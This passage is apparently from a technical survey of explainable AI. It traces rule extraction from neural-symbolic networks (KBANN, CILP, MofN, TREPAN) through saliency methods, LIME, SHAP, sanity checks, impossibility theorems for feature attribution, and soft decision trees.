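In logic programming, ¬in_treatment holds if the program gives no way to derive in_treatment. Write T_P for the operation that takes the statements currently assumed true and returns everything the program derives from them in one step. In CILP, each statement has an input unit and an output unit, and each rule has a hidden unit between them. One pass through the network computes one application of T_P. CILP then copies the outputs back to the inputs and runs the network again:

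| Pass | Statements the network makes true |
|---|---|
| 1 | over_60, smoker |
| 2 | over_60, smoker, high_risk |
| 3 | over_60, smoker, high_risk, refer |
| 4 | no change |

The set that no longer changes is a fixed point of T_P, and logicians take it as the meaning of the program. Some programs have no fixed point. For example, the single rule p ← ¬p makes p true on one pass and false on the next, forever. The theorem applies to a large class of programs without this defect, called acceptable programs. For these, the network settles into the program's unique fixed point from any starting state.

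d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019), in *Neural-Symbolic Computing*, count KBANN and CILP among the most influential models that combine logical reasoning with neural learning. The theorem gives a perfect explanation of the network, as long as nobody trains it. Each hidden unit corresponds to one rule because the designer set its weights. Training changes the weights, and the units may then compute something else.

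Towell and Shavlik considered a way to limit this, by adding a penalty for moving weights away from their starting values:

penalty = λ Σᵢ (ωᵢ − ωᵢ⁰)² / (1 + (ωᵢ − ωᵢ⁰)²)

Here ωᵢ⁰ is the starting value of weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving one weight by 10 adds 0.99λ to the penalty, whereas moving ten weights by 1 each adds 5λ, so the penalty pushes training toward a few large corrections rather than many small ones. A reader would then have fewer changes to understand. The reported experiments, whose aim was accuracy, did not use the penalty.

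### How to sort and judge extraction methods

The obvious way to extract rules from a unit is to try combinations of inputs and write down those that activate it. A unit with 20 true-or-false inputs has over a million combinations. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first extraction method to 1988, when Saito and Nakano worked on a medical diagnosis network with 23 outputs. They limited each rule to at most four conditions and still extracted more than 400 rules for a single output.

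Many other methods followed, and Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed a way to classify them. Their motive was explanation, without which they thought trained networks might never reach their full potential. They compared methods by the kind of rule produced, the quality of the rules, the computing time needed, how much of the network's internal structure the method uses, and whether it works only on specially designed or trained networks.

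This last dimension, which they called translucency, has three values. A decompositional method extracts rules for each hidden and output unit and then combines them. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and describes only how outputs depend on inputs. An eclectic method examines the units but produces rules that go directly from inputs to outputs.

The clinic's network for spotting disagreement about smoking shows why this matters. A pedagogical method would find the surrogate's two rules. A decompositional method would find these:

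one_or_more ← form

one_or_more ← notes

both ← form ∧ notes

flag ← one_or_more ∧ ¬both

Only the second set predicts what happens if someone holds the second hidden unit at 0, because the rule for "both" then never applies.

For the quality of the rules, the classification has four criteria, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues define as follows:

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the rules give the correct answer |
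| Fidelity | How often the rules give the network's answer |
| Consistency | Whether rules from different training runs give the same answers |
| Comprehensibility | How many rules there are, and how many conditions each has |

Three of these criteria compare answers and the fourth measures size. None measures faithfulness, so both explanations of the clinic's network get perfect scores for accuracy and fidelity. Translucency comes closer to measuring it, but it classifies the method without testing the result.

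### M-of-N rules

An extracted rule set can be very long simply because "and" and "or" are poorly suited to describing networks. A unit adds up evidence, so it often computes something like an M-of-N rule, such as "at least six of these ten conditions hold". One of the starting rules for splice junctions is an M-of-N rule that applies if at least six of ten positions contain a C or a T. Expressing it with "and" and "or" takes 210 separate rules, one for each way to choose six positions from ten.

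MofN, the extraction method that completed the cycle for KBANN, finds such rules from the weights. Suppose a unit has a bias of 6 and five true-or-false inputs, with weights 4.1, 4.0, 3.9, 0.3 and −0.2. The method groups similar weights and replaces each weight with its group's average, which gives three weights of 4 and two of 0.05. The first three inputs contribute 0, 4, 8 or 12 to the sum. The other two add at most 0.1, too little to affect whether the sum exceeds 6, so the method drops them. It then readjusts the biases with the weights held fixed and reads off the rule that the unit is on if at least two of the first three conditions hold.

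MofN avoids searching through all combinations, but it changes the network before extracting rules from it, so the rules describe a rounded version of the network. In tests on artificial problems, the extracted rules were sometimes correct where the network was not. The network had fitted its training examples perfectly but had also picked up accidental correlations through its many small weights, which the method removed. This helps anyone who wants accurate rules, but it makes the rules a worse explanation of the network's behaviour because they leave out the cause of its mistakes.

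MofN also relies on the names that the expert gave to the units. If the starting rules lack a concept that the task requires, training may change an existing unit to cover it, and the extracted rule then uses the old name for something else. The driving system that learned to treat pedestrians as red lights had a closely related problem.

### TREPAN: growing a tree by querying the network

MofN needs a network built from rules. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, removed this requirement with an algorithm called TREPAN, which trains a decision tree as a surrogate for the network. TREPAN does not use the network's weights and would work on any other kind of classifier.

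Ordinary tree learners run short of data because each split divides the examples between two branches. By the fourth or fifth level, there may be only a handful left for choosing the next split. TREPAN can generate as many examples as needed and use the network to label them. In these experiments, it chose each split using at least 1,000 examples that satisfied all the conditions on the path to that point.

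TREPAN decides which part of the tree to extend next by calculating

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is how often the tree agrees with the network on them. A node that 30% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 0.8, scores 0.06. A node that only 5% reach, with a fidelity of 0.5, scores 0.025 and has to wait. At the chosen node, TREPAN finds the best single condition and then tries to improve it by adding others to make an M-of-N test. It stops when the tree has 15 internal nodes, or earlier if nearly all inputs at each remaining node get the same answer from the network.

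Craven and Shavlik compared the trees with the networks and with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns trees directly from the data:

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

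The TREPAN tree was more accurate than the C4.5 tree on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. The TREPAN trees were also small, with an average of 10 internal nodes for protein-coding DNA, compared with 155 for C4.5. Learning a small tree from a trained network can thus produce a more accurate tree than learning it from the raw data.

The fidelity figures are less reassuring. On promoters, the tree and the network disagreed on one sequence in seven. Because there are only two possible answers, either the tree or the network was right each time. Judging by the accuracy figures, the tree was right in about two of every five disagreements. In those cases it classified the DNA correctly but misrepresented the network's answer.

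TREPAN's way of generating examples also has a drawback, because it draws each feature's value separately, according to how common that value is in the training data. If age and blood pressure usually rise together, TREPAN will still produce many old patients with low blood pressure and young patients with high blood pressure. The tree has a limited size, and part of it may then describe how the network classifies patients who are rare in reality.

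### Rules with a guarantee

A high fidelity score on a test set doesn't guarantee that the extracted rules match the network on other inputs, so some researchers wanted rules they could prove. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* uses validity interval analysis, which gives each unit a range of possible values and works out what the ranges imply for the rest of the network. Suppose that in the KBANN unit for D ← A ∧ B ∧ ¬C, A and B are 1 while C can be anything from 0 to 0.25. The sum minus the bias is then between 1 and 2, so the output always exceeds 0.5. This proves a rule for infinitely many inputs at once. If C can be anything from 0 to 1, the result is between −2 and 2 and the proof fails. Craven and Shavlik point out that the technique can check a proposed M-of-N rule, but that Thrun had not found a way to search for a concise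 set of rules.

In 2001, Artur d'Avila Garcez, Krysia Broda and Dov Gabbay published a search method that they called sound, meaning that every rule it extracts is true of the network. The method uses an ordering of the inputs. If all of a unit's weights are positive, making another input true can only raise its output. Suppose a unit has weights of 4, 2 and 2 for A, B and C, and a threshold of 5. The search starts with all three true, which activates the unit. It then tries the pairs and finds that A with B and A with C also activate it, but B with C does not. B alone, C alone and no true inputs must therefore fail too, so the search skips them. It then tests A alone, which also fails. After five of the eight possible tests, the search has established that the unit is on exactly when A and B are true or A and C are true.

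The method can handle a negative weight in a single unit by treating "not C" as the input, but a whole network can still break the ordering. In the clinic's network, for example, one mention of smoking leads to a flag and a second mention removes it. Garcez, Broda and Gabbay therefore divided such networks into parts that do respect the ordering, extracted rules from each part, and combined them. To keep the combination sound, they made the most cautious assumption about how active each hidden unit is. This makes the method incomplete, because it can no longer prove some rules that are true of the network.

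The search can also take very long. If a unit needs any ten of its twenty inputs, the search must find 184,756 smallest combinations, and each further input adds more. All the extraction methods of this period involved some compromise to avoid the full search. MofN altered the network, TREPAN's results could disagree with it, and the sound method could miss rules and still be slow. The networks usually had a single hidden layer, and extraction from networks with many layers became a separate subject only later.

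### Why variables were hard

The toy medical rule originally had a variable, X, for the patient, which the CILP version dropped. This works as long as the network deals with one patient at a time, since every statement is then about the same person. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, criticised this restriction in a 1988 reply to Smolensky, calling it the "propositional fixation" of connectionism. Connectionist systems could describe one fixed object by its properties, but could not express a relation between several objects.

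Relations need first-order logic, which has variables. An example is the rule for grandparents:

grandparent(X, Z) ← parent(X, Y) ∧ parent(Y, Z)

Towell and Shavlik excluded such rules from KBANN because the learning algorithms of the time could not handle variables. Propositionalisation avoids variables by replacing the rule with a separate copy for each choice of people. For 100 people, the grandparent rule becomes 100 × 100 × 100 copies, which need a million hidden units in a network like CILP's. Training that corrects one copy doesn't affect the others, so the network doesn't learn a general rule that could be read out. Fodor and Pylyshyn had made the same complaint about nodes for "A and B".

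If the logic can also build new terms from old ones, such as "the successor of X" for numbers, there are infinitely many statements. *A Note on the Relationships between Logic Programs and Neural Networks* (2000) identifies this as the main obstacle, since no network has infinitely many units to represent them.

SHRUTI, a system by Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde from the early 1990s, solved the binding problem with timing. It divides time into repeated cycles and gives each person or thing its own moment in the cycle. To represent that John gives Mary a book, the unit for "giver" fires at the same moment as the unit for John, and the unit for "recipient" at the same moment as the unit for Mary. The rule that whoever receives something owns it consists of two connections, one from "recipient" to "owner" and one from "gift" to "possession". These connections pass the timing along,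 so "owner" fires in step with the unit for Mary, or for anyone else who is the recipient. The same two connections therefore work for any recipient and any gift, as a rule with variables would.

But a cycle has room for only a limited number of distinct moments, so SHRUTI could track only a few people or things at once. It also restricted which rules could use the same variable twice. Its designers wired in the rules by hand, so the problem of learning them remained.

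Steffen Hölldobler and colleagues took a different approach in the 1990s. They encoded a whole infinite set of true statements as a single number. Take a program that defines the even numbers:

even(0) ←

even(X + 1) ← ¬even(X)

A single number in base 4 can encode which of the statements even(0), even(1), even(2), … are true. The first digit after the point is 1 if even(0) is true and 0 if it is false, the second digit is set the same way for even(1), and so on. If only the statements for 0, 2, 4 and so on are true, the number is 0.101010…, which equals 4/15.

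Applying the program once to a set of statements changes its number x into another number. The first rule contributes 1/4. The second swaps every 1 and 0 and moves them along one place, which contributes (1/3 − x)/4, because 1/3 is the number with a 1 in every place. The total is

f(x) = 1/3 − x/4

This simple function encodes the whole program. Applying it repeatedly, starting from 0, which represents nothing being true, gives 0.333, 0.25, 0.271, 0.266 and so on, approaching 4/15 (about 0.2667). This limit represents the correct meaning of the program for infinitely many numbers.

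Funahashi proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Many logic programs become continuous functions under this encoding, so a network can approximate each of them. Feeding the network's output back into its input then approximates the program's meaning.

This proof that networks can represent first-order logic is impressive, but it was hard to use. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not how to find it or how large it must be. Each additional statement also requires more precision. Whether 9 is even depends on the tenth place after the point, where a 1 is worth less than a millionth. Any real network is accurate only up to some place, so its output is unreliable for statements beyond it. The units also have no individual meanings, so the network lacks the direct match between units and statements that made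 KBANN and CILP readable.

Progress on learning relations was slow. Guillame-Bert, Broda and d'Avila Garcez still reported few results from neural-symbolic systems in *First-order Logic Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*. Propositionalisation remained in use because it suits networks, though d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues note that it tends to generate many irrelevant clauses. Later researchers turned to other methods, such as including logical formulas in the training objective.

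### Explanation among the aims of the field

Researchers working on these problems began holding regular workshops on neural-symbolic learning and reasoning in 2005. A project description from that February, in Lehmann (2005), *Extracting Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, gives the field's aim as combining the advantages of neural networks and logic programs. It describes extracting logic programs from networks as one of the field's fundamental questions.

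*Neural-Symbolic Cognitive Reasoning* (d'Avila Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay, 2009) sets out the advantages more clearly. Networks learn efficiently from examples, generalise well and tolerate faults. Symbolic systems can both describe things and tell them apart, and can explain their inferences, for example through automated proofs. The book's aims were better intelligent systems and models that would help people understand cognition.

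Explanation was therefore an aim from the start, but usually not the main one. In *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement*, Mooney and Shavlik (2021) recall that researchers who refined expert rules with data in the 1990s mainly wanted more accuracy than rules or data alone could give. Towell and Shavlik mark extraction as optional in their outline of KBANN. Andrews and colleagues put explanation first, but they were writing specifically about extraction.

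The field also took an explanation to be a set of rules in the expert's vocabulary, or a proof made from them, that covered the whole network rather than a single decision. This suited small networks whose inputs already had names, such as the letter at a given position in a DNA sequence. Mooney and Shavlik concede that the work on refining rules never had the lasting impact of some other research of its time, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues find that publications on rule extraction declined after the 1990s, possibly because interest in neural networks had fallen. When that interest returned, the most successful networks took pixels as input, so they had no named inputs from which to write rules.

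## Explanation methods that do without symbols, 2013 to 2020

In 2012 a convolutional network won the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs, with an error rate of 16.4% against 26.1% for the runner-up. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) reports these figures and adds that researchers had little insight into how such networks worked and so could improve them only by trial and error.

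The rule-extraction methods of the 1990s were of little help with images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and a rule about any single number would be meaningless to a reader.

### Why explainable AI started afresh

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, gave its reasons for funding this research in a 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Early symbolic systems could trace their inferences, but they were expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. Learned models worked better but were harder to explain. DARPA wanted to make machine learning explainable rather than revive the older systems.

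DARPA suggested three strategies in its call. Researchers could train deep networks to learn features that are easier to explain, develop other kinds of models that people can read, or experiment on a finished model as a black box and infer an approximate explanation. TREPAN had used the black-box approach in the 1990s, but DARPA's example was LIME, a method published earlier in 2016. The programme ran for four years from May 2017. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) says it focused largely on explaining individual decisions of trained deep networks.

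DARPA also judged explanations differently from Andrews and colleagues, whose criteria for extracted rules did not involve users. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha judge an explanation by how much it helps people. The programme's 11 development teams had to compare users who received full explanations, partial explanations or none, and measure their satisfaction, understanding, performance and trust. This is a sensible test of usefulness but not of faithfulness, because Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system of random highlights would pass it.

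In 2016 the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires "meaningful information" about automated decisions. Many researchers read it as creating a right to explanation. Stan and colleagues list the regulation, DARPA's programme and a 2017 workshop among the events that revived interest in explanation. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to 2004, but it became popular only after DARPA adopted it.

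### Gradient saliency

The new methods mostly produced feature attributions, which give each part of the input a score for its influence on one output. For images, the scores form a heat map called a saliency map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the case where the answer is obvious. If a network's score for "dog" were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to a given image I₀ it behaves approximately like one:

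S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Each number in w is a gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one input changes slightly. Backpropagation computes all of them in a single pass. A pixel's saliency is the largest gradient among its three colour values, ignoring sign.

Simonyan and colleagues used these maps to locate objects in a contest where other entrants trained on marked locations. Their network, trained only on image labels, had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. This shows that the maps contain information about where objects are. It is weaker evidence that they are faithful, because a network may recognise an object by its surroundings, which a faithful map would then highlight.

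Gradients also describe only the effect of very small changes. The toy medical unit, whose weights are both 10, gives an output of 0.993 for an older smoker. The gradient for either input is 10 × 0.993 × 0.007, or about 0.07, so neither input seems to matter much. But setting either one to 0 reduces the output to 0.007. The gradient is small because σ is nearly flat where the output is 0.993, a problem known as saturation.

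Integrated Gradients, published in 2017, deals with saturation by comparing the input with a baseline, such as a black image. It averages the gradient for each feature along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the feature's input and baseline values. With a baseline of zeros, each of the older smoker's inputs scores 0.497, and together they account for nearly all of the output.

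### LIME

LIME needs no gradients, so it works on any model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, begin by dividing the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels. LIME then explains one decision in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input by removing random parts, for example by greying out patches.
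2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the results, using only a few parts, and present its coefficients as the explanation.

The linear model g minimises the weighted error

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / s²)

where f is the original model, x the input, z an altered copy, D a measure of distance and s a width that the user chooses. LIME is thus a surrogate like TREPAN's tree, but for the neighbourhood of one input.

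Take the toy medical rule, "x AND y", for a patient with x = 1 (over 60) and y = 1 (smoker). Suppose removing one part halves a copy's weight. The best linear model is then −0.44 + 0.67x + 0.67y:

| x, y | Weight | x AND y | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.44 |

The fit is best at the patient and worst at the most distant copy, as intended. But the scores depend on the width s. If s is so large that all four copies have nearly equal weight, both scores fall from 0.67 to 0.5, although neither the patient nor the rule has changed. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting LIME's linear models involves several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

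Ribeiro and colleagues tested the faithfulness of LIME's explanations on interpretable models that used at most ten features for any decision. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. They also identified cases where LIME must fail. For example, it explains an image by selecting patches, so it cannot explain a model that labels photographs "retro" based on the sepia tint of the whole picture.

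### SHAP, and three functions with the same scores

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted to replace such choices with principles. Their method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the inputs are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The score of input i is

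φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, S runs over all sets of inputs that exclude i, and f(S) is the output when the model has only the inputs in S. The formula gives the average change in the output when i is added, over all possible orders of adding the inputs one at a time.

Lundberg and Lee proved that no other way of dividing the output into one score per input has all of these properties:

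- The scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.
- An absent input scores zero.
- If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every situation, its score does not fall.

They also found a set of weights for which LIME's linear model gives exactly the Shapley values. For the medical rule, these weights yield 0.5 for each input.

Each additional input doubles the number of subsets, so SHAP usually estimates the values from samples. To represent an absent input, it averages the model's output over values that the input might have had. The usual shortcut treats inputs as independent, so SHAP, like TREPAN, may query the model about unrealistic cases.

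Even exact Shapley values can hide what a model computes. Let the baseline be 0 and both inputs 1, and compare the medical rule with the average of x and y and with "x OR y":

| Function | Neither input | x only | y only | Both | Score of x | Score of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x AND y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| (x + y) / 2 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| x OR y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

For AND, the first input to arrive adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each adds ½ on average. For the average of the two inputs, each adds ½ in either order. For OR, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0.

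The scores are identical, but the functions imply very different advice for a smoker. If the patient stops smoking, the risk falls to 0 under AND, falls to ½ under the average, and stays at 1 under OR. A rule would show this difference, but one number per input can't, because the functions differ in how they combine the inputs. LIME does a little better, since its linear model fits the average perfectly and the other two badly, and a user who checks the error will notice. Researchers have also developed scores for interactions between inputs, which distinguish AND from an average.

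### The sanity checks

By 2018 there were many kinds of saliency map, and researchers often chose between them by how convincing the pictures looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that don't rely on appearance.

One test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes the network should change. The other test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network has learned no real connection between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

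Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on a large ImageNet network and on smaller networks for digits and clothing:

| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the gradient for each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients to weight the outputs of the last convolutional layer | Passed |
| Guided Backprop | Takes gradients, but discards negative values on the way back | Failed |
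| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backprop | Failed |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Multiply gradients by pixel values | Mixed |

When the weights became random, the maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same. In one example, Guided Backprop's maps of a child's hand X-ray were virtually indistinguishable whether the network had been trained to estimate age or had entirely random weights. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no network.

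With Integrated Gradients, a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores no longer matched those of the original map. The bird remained visible because the method multiplies gradients by the pixel values. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so their scores are 0 whatever the gradient is, and the digit shows up even if the gradients are pure noise.

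Whether a method passes depends on how much its maps are required to change. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) randomised weights in networks that detect lung disease. A method passed if its maps from before and after randomisation differed at least as much as maps of two unrelated images. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM passed. Some failures could also be fixed. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient × input so that the digit disappears from the map when it should.

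Adebayo and colleagues intended the tests as a first filter, "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Researchers now use them that way. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, includes weight randomisation as a routine check on a new image model's maps. Passing shows that a map depends on what the network has learned, but the map may still be misleading.

### The impossibility theorems

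Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether attributions can answer the questions people use them for. One question is whether raising an input would raise the output, as when a loan applicant wants to know what to change. Another is whether the output depends at all on an input, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

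A model with one input shows the core of the proof. Suppose a loan score depends only on income, the baseline income is 0 and the applicant's income is 1. Completeness then fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0). Here are three models, each made of straight lines between the points shown, with the last line continuing past 1:

| Model | f(0) | f(0.5) | f(1) | Attribution | Effect of slightly more income |
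|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Raises the score |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | Lowers the score |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Raises the score |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but the applicant would need opposite advice under each. A and C have different attributions even though they behave identically near the applicant. The attribution depends on the model's behaviour at the baseline, which can be anything, while the applicant is asking about incomes near 1.

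The theorem generalises this to any model class rich enough to include such piecewise linear functions, as neural networks are. Let p be the lowest probability, over all models whose output rises with the input, that a user who sees only the attribution correctly answers "rises". Let q be the corresponding probability for models whose output falls. Then

p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing. In one study of cancer drug trials, researchers inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, but Model C shows why this inference is unsafe.

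This result covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For a simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, varied single inputs by up to 10% of their range, and compared the actual effects with those the attributions implied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test is harsh because it concerns individual pixels, while people usually look at regions of a heat map.

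All these methods are still exact for linear models, and gradients are still reliable for sufficiently small changes. For other uses, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to detect whether a 5% change in one input can move the output by 1%. Five random queries detect this with 92% probability. Checking ten inputs jointly takes about 20,000 queries, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

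*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a limit on ranking inputs by their attributions. Suppose two inputs are so strongly correlated that some equally accurate models rely mainly on one and some on the other. A ranking that is faithful to each model will change when someone retrains the model, and a ranking that stays the same will be wrong for some models. The only way to avoid both problems is to leave the two inputs unranked. The paper gives its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and offers a template for disclosing the instability to regulators. Outsiders who fit their own model to a secret score, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, face a version of this problem.

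### What attributions are good for

The best evidence in favour of attributions comes from people who used them to find mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with LIME's highlighted patches:

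| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, although there was no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. In another experiment, a classifier sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. On ordinary web pages its accuracy was only 57.3%. People with no training in machine learning then used LIME's explanations to choose words to delete, and after three short rounds the retrained classifiers did much better on those pages.

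None of this contradicts the impossibility theorems. The students did not need a guarantee, because a highlighted patch of snow suggests a hypothesis that anyone can test by editing the picture. Used like this, an attribution only has to be right often enough to be worth following up. This reasoning does not extend to using an attribution as the final answer, for example to tell an applicant why a bank refused a loan.

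Recent reviews take a similar view. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, call the methods useful diagnostic tools, but warn that LIME and SHAP can mislead when inputs are correlated and that users often trust them too much. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, add that the field still has no agreed measure of which explanation method is better, and that attackers can manipulate the explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) goes further, calling for a "paradigm shift".

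The DARPA teams had meanwhile learned that users' misunderstandings are hard to correct. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) report that people formed "fantastically wrong" ideas of how an AI system worked and often kept them. The researchers concluded that explanations must be closely tailored to the situation.

A more basic objection is that attributions relate inputs to outputs but leave out the steps in between. Stan and colleagues consider highlighted pixels and features shallow for this reason, and prefer rules, which can express how inputs combine. To get such rules from a deep image network, researchers first had to find something inside it that the rules could refer to.

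## Extracting rules from deep networks, 2014 to 2026

Decompositional methods, which extract rules one unit at a time, scale badly with depth. The rules for an output refer to units in the layer below, so a reader must replace each of those units with its own rules, and so on down to the input. Even if every unit needed only one rule with three conditions, an output ten layers up would depend on 59,049 conditions, each about a single pixel. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) lists this repeated substitution as one reason older extraction methods fail on modern networks.

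### Soft decision trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, concluded that it was wiser not to interpret hidden units at all. Like Craven and Shavlik with TREPAN, they trained a decision tree to imitate the network. An ordinary tree tests one input at a time, which means little when the inputs are pixels, so each node of their tree examines the whole image. It has a learned filter w, with one weight per pixel, and computes

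p = σ(β(w·x + b))

Here p is the probability of taking the right branch, and a larger β pushes p closer to 0 or 1. If w·x + b is 1, p is 0.73 when β is 1 and 0.99 when β is 5. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along the path to it, so two branches with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

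All these quantities change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can train every node at once. The tree classifies an image using the most probable leaf, and the explanation is the list of filters on the path to that leaf. Averaging over all leaves is slightly more accurate, but then every filter in the tree is part of the explanation.

The tree learns from a blend of the correct labels and the network's output probabilities, a technique called distillation. If the network gives a badly written 3 a 20% chance of being an 8, that is more informative than the label alone. Distillation made the trees more accurate on all three tasks:

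| Task | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Outcomes of Connect Four positions | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Capital letters, from numerical measurements | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

Some of the filters are easy to read. In a smaller tree for digits, one node only separates 3s from 8s, and its filter responds to ink in the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8.

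Frosst and Hinton recommend using the tree in place of the network when explanations are essential. They do not present it as an account of the network, and write that it "works in a completely different way". Replacing the network avoids the question of faithfulness, since the filters on the path are exactly what the tree computes. On digits, however, the tree makes four times as many errors as the network. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trains a soft tree directly to make maintenance decisions, without the imitation step, and then turns its branches into yes-or-no tests.

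Wagner (2022), in *Reasoning About What Has Been Learned*, tried the method on harder images:

| Images | Network accuracy | Distilled tree accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99% | 91% | 92–93% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 93% | 78–83% | 81–83% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 95% | about 35% | not reported |

The trees for digits and clothing had four or five levels. On photographs, Wagner tried up to eight levels, but the extra depth barely helped, and distillation added less than one percentage point. The filters were also unreadable. Wagner's explanation is that each node can only compute a weighted sum of raw pixels, while objects in photographs appear in many positions and from many angles.

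For example, when two of four lamps in a ring are lit, they are neighbours in four arrangements and opposite each other in two. No cutoff on a weighted sum of the lamps can separate these two groups, because each lamp is lit in half of the arrangements in each group, so the sum has the same average for both. A convolutional network can apply one test for two lit neighbours at every position. A tree needs additional nodes to cover the different positions, and a photograph has far more positions than a ring of four lamps.

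### Rules for one layer at a time

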